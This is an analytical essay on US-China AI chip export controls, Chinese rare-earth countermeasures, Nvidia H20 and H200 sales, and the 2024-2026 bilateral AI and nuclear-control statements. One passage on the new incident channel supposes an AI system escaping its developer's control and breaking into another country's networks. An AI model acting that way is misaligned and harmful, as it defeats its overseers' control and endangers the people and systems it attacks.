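On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It said China used such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights.

The rule covered any chip above a set performance, whoever the buyer was, so Alibaba lost access along with the People's Liberation Army. American officials defended this breadth by pointing out that Beijing can make companies share technology with the military, and that outsiders can't check whether it does. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal goes beyond keeping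 American chips out of Chinese weapons, so the controls fit a conflict of interest over who leads at least as well as they fit a fear of those weapons.

The first US export controls covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data very fast, so Nvidia slowed its chips' connections and kept selling to China. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 of these altered chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed the gap by restricting chips based on processing power alone, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20.

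Beijing responded slowly. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and restricted purchases from the American chipmaker Micron in May 2023. It did not begin requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, until that August. This was a mild response from a government that had supposedly just lost its chance in a decisive race, though it may have had no stronger measure ready.

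### China's investment in its own chips

China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls. The state set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in 2019 with 204 billion and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion. The second was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so by this crude estimate the controls account for at most 44 billion yuan of it, or about $6 billion. But the estimate relies on the growth between only two funds, and the second was itself partly a response to the United States cutting the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts in 2018.

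The controls probably changed Chinese demand more than Chinese subsidies. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better and most of the software ran on them. According to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), Alibaba's chief executive says the company is now training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Trump acknowledged on 20 November 2026 that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

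China's chip programme does little to show whether the rivalry is a security dilemma or comes from a Chinese desire to dominate Asia. The US controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to escape American pressure, which fits a security dilemma. But a China that wanted to dominate Asia would also build chip factories, and would probably start before facing any controls.

### Minerals in return for chips

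Beijing's use of minerals is easier to interpret because its moves closely followed American ones. Caras y Caretas' *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto* (2026) and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describe most of this sequence.

| American move | Chinese move | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: tighter limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 3 December 2024: a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 |
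| 2 April 2025: high tariffs on most countries | 4 April 2025: export controls on seven rare earths | 2 |
| 29 September 2025: export controls extended to companies that blacklisted Chinese firms own | 9 October 2025: much broader rare-earth controls | 10 |
| 30 October 2025: a one-year suspension of the September rule | 30 October 2025: a one-year suspension of the October controls | 0 |
| 16 November 2026: limits on AI chips for data centres in third countries | 24 November 2026: a two-month extension of the pause on the 2024 ban | 8 |

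Beijing restricted gallium exports ten months after the first US chip controls, but in 2024 it banned them one day after a new round of controls. An export ban takes more than a day to draft, so officials must have prepared this one in advance. A government acting defensively to deter further restrictions would do that, but so would one waiting for an excuse to cut off exports.

China's broader rare-earth controls of October 2025 look less defensive. They were a reply to an American rule of September that had hit thousands of Chinese-owned companies, but they threatened manufacturers almost everywhere. They would have required a Chinese licence for many goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Beijing also planned to review case by case any sale of rare earths for making the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

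Three weeks later the two presidents met in Busan, and each side agreed to suspend its new measures in exchange for the other doing the same, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, which took the terms from the Chinese Commerce Ministry. Two security-seeking states would make this trade, but so would two states with opposed aims that could hurt each other badly, so it does little to show which description fits. The truce is stronger evidence against the idea that either government would accept any economic loss to stay ahead.

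In November 2025 China also paused its 2024 ban but kept some restrictions. According to the Commerce Ministry's announcement, carried in People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the pause covers only the second clause of that order. China still prohibits exports of dual-use items to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA. Similarly, Washington licenses chips for Chinese companies but not for the Chinese army. Both governments seem to regard military uses as the dangerous ones and civilian uses as something to bargain with.

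Neither side is satisfied with how the other has kept the bargain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the White House, in its account of the September 2026 summit, said it was still working to return rare-earth shipments "to appropriate levels". Rare-earth shipments are easy to count, so if the two sides cannot agree about them, they will find it much harder to agree on whether the other is keeping a promise about training runs.

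### The H20, banned in April and back on sale in July

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which in practice stopped the sales. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

American officials gave two reasons for changing their minds about the chip sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the sales to the trade talks, in which China had agreed to release rare-earth magnets. Lutnick also argued on television that the United States should sell China its fourth-best chip so that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology. Neither reason fits a government that expects a race to AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years. In such a race, China's long-term reliance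 on American technology would matter little, and access to magnets would not justify the risk of selling the chips.

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying H20s after the reversal, even though a frightened China should have welcomed it and a racing China should have bought as many of the chips as it could. At the end of July, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips could be secretly tracked or switched off. Nvidia denied it, but the suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed a law to put location tracking in exported chips. The officials' discouragement of purchases followed. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

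Lutnick's boast may have been partly to blame. Press reports at the time suggested that Chinese leaders found it insulting, and a concession does little to reassure when the side offering it describes it as a trap. The episode is therefore a weak test of how Beijing would treat a sincere concession.

### Licences for the H200

In early December 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he was unsure whether China would accept the H200 chip even if Washington approved it, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Days later, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department set the terms, which included a check for military uses and a limit on China's share of the chips.

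Beijing again held its companies back. Nvidia had sold none of these chips in China by the spring of 2026, and in November Bessent was still speaking of "a paucity of orders", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. So Chinese buyers can have received few, if any, by the middle of the year. Bessent explained that the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were probably many years behind.

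### Would a believer in a decisive race sell these chips?

The decision to allow H200 sales to China is hard to reconcile with the full race story, because a president who believed that story would not give up half of the American advantage in compute for a share of Nvidia's revenue. Sales that doubled China's compute would have cut that advantage from about 16 times to about 8 times.

But Trump talks as if he believes in the race. On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred name for AI, short for "super intelligence". In September he had claimed that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", well above what most measurements show. He may feel safe selling chips because he overrates this lead. If so, his misperception makes the rivalry milder, and better information about Chinese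 progress would make it worse.

According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump also suggested that China might be allowed Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. That is roughly the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. It suits a long commercial contest in which the leader earns money from older products.

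Trump's officials disagree with one another, so it is risky to infer a single American belief from the administration's actions. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Bessent complained shortly before the Shenzhen summit that Lutnick's department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales. The decision shows that belief in a decisive race did not control American policy in December 2025, though some of the people who carried out that policy may well have held that belief.

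### Would a racing government decline them?

Refusing Nvidia's chips suits a government that can wait for domestic production to grow. Suppose China makes one unit of computing power this year. If it also imports one unit a year, its own output grows by 40% a year, because Chinese chipmakers lose customers to Nvidia. If it refuses the imports, its own output grows by 60% a year. Refusing would then give China less new computing power in each of the first three years, but more from the fourth year on.

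| New supply in each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With imports | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Without imports | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 10.5 |

With these invented growth rates, refusal brings more new chips from the fourth year on, but the total stock does not catch up until the sixth year because old chips remain useful.

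Fear of being cut off again also favours refusal. If Washington stopped the imports after the second year, China would make 2.0 units in the third year, compared with 2.6 if it had refused from the start. This fear was reasonable, because the H20 had gone from legal to banned to legal within four months. Beijing's choice therefore fits a security-seeking state with a long horizon very well, but it also fits a revisionist state that is in no hurry.

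Refusing the H200s set China back less than it seems, because Chinese companies had other ways to get good chips. They could rent computing power from data centres in South-East Asia that had Nvidia's best chips, and some bought smuggled ones. Huang told Congress in December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Beijing could have wanted to reach AGI quickly and still turned away legal H200s to help Huawei, while Chinese AI companies trained on better chips abroad. This is the best objection to treating the refusal as proof that Beijing isn't racing. But if Beijing had been racing as fast as it could, it would have wanted both the rented chips and the H200s.

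### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted against the rented chips by requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The immediate cause was a scandal, not a new estimate of Chinese progress. Huang had admitted to an affair with a former executive of a Singaporean data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American intelligence reportedly believed she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called that claim a smear.

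A News reports that the restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models. They have also made Beijing's attitude to the H200 a much better test of whether China is sprinting than it was before. If Beijing keeps declining H200s now that its companies are losing the alternative, the case that China is not sprinting becomes considerably stronger. A sudden rush of orders could come from ordinary commercial need as easily as from a decision to race.

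Beijing at first responded more mildly than it had before. The Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The next day Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport and embraced him. Five days after their talks, the ministry extended the pause on the mineral ban.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Chinese officials blame the new rule on divisions within the administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping the next one. If she is right, Beijing distinguished between the president and his officials and waited, contrary to what Jervis's spiral model predicts. It also had an economic reason to wait, because new mineral controls would have ended the tariff truce. The extension runs only until 27 January 2027, about two weeks after that truce expires, so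 China can reimpose the ban soon if the talks fail.

The two governments now explain their own conduct in almost the same way. 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* that on 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry called American limits on chips and overseas computing an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, and described China's own new trade laws as defensive and aimed at no particular country. American officials defend their controls as national security measures and regard China's as coercion. Beijing has since proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking.

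### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Offers should reveal more than restrictions, because a state that wants only safety has a reason to accept a fair offer. So far, however, the two governments have made each other offers that require them to give up very little.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. An analyst quoted in South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden summit hit pause on troubled US-China relations* said afterwards that China believed, "correctly or incorrectly", that the United States was determined to block its rise. At the first talks, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese diplomats objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

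The United States and China did agree on one point, the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After their presidents met in Peru on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed this, and the Chinese readout included the same commitment. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak news report, quotes the American text, which adds that both leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

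The United States had already adopted this policy on its own in 2022, so it gave up nothing. China made a small concession. It had broken off nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but four months later it agreed to a nuclear commitment.

Such a statement is consistent with any of the explanations, since even two states in deadlock would want to avoid being destroyed because of a software fault. The statement also did not improve relations in other areas. Sixteen days later Washington tightened the chip controls, and the day after that Beijing banned the sale of gallium.

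### The AI dialogue and incident channel

Talks on AI resumed in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement that the two sides held the first session of the new dialogue during their eighth round of economic consultations. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The same officials therefore lead both the AI safety talks and the tariff negotiations, and either side could use one as leverage in the other.

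During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The brief Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), refers to artificial intelligence and its "risks and benefits", but the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term.

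The difference in names is probably not very significant here, because Trump told reporters that he prefers "super intelligence" only because "artificial" sounds fake. It would matter more if each side meant a different technology. An American official who thinks the talks are about machines far more capable than people and a Chinese official who thinks they are about software in general could agree to every sentence and still disagree about what they had promised. Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its technology to China.

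An incident channel addresses misperception directly. If a Chinese AI system escaped its developer's control and broke into American networks, a quick call from Beijing could keep Washington from mistaking the intrusion for an attack. But Washington would have to believe Beijing, which would make the same call if the attack were real. Existing channels have also failed when needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. The new channel will be evidence that the two sides can communicate in a crisis only once one side has used it and the other has answered.

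### What happened in November 2026

Both governments said in September that the dialogue would meet again in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網, gave the date as the 27th, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. As of 4 December, neither government seems to have announced a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. Without a published outcome, the November round cannot count as evidence for any explanation.

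The presidents themselves discussed AI on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said on American television that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions and AI should not run major military operations by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, a broader phrase that does not mention armed forces.

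| Date | American account | Chinese account | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | None |
| September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue by November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue in November, and a channel for incidents | None, though each side would notice if the other stopped attending or answering |
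| November 2026 | People must take part in any military decision that involves AI (Bessent, on television) | AI must always remain under human control | None |

The 2024 statement was narrower than Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement but much firmer, because both governments wrote it down. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of what counts as human involvement under the newer agreement. A commander might approve a whole operation and let the software choose each target, or might have to confirm every strike, and either could count. Both countries' armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, so each has a reason to prefer the looser reading.

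In a declaration issued in Shenzhen the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, commented that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. China has held this position for years, which is reasonable if it fears being locked into inferiority and equally convenient if it wants to catch up before negotiating.

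In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This offer would require a larger commitment than a telephone line. If the exchange came to include test results, Beijing would learn more than Washington, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and American testers can already examine them. Washington's willingness to go through with such an exchange would therefore be a better sign of American aims than anything it has agreed to so far.
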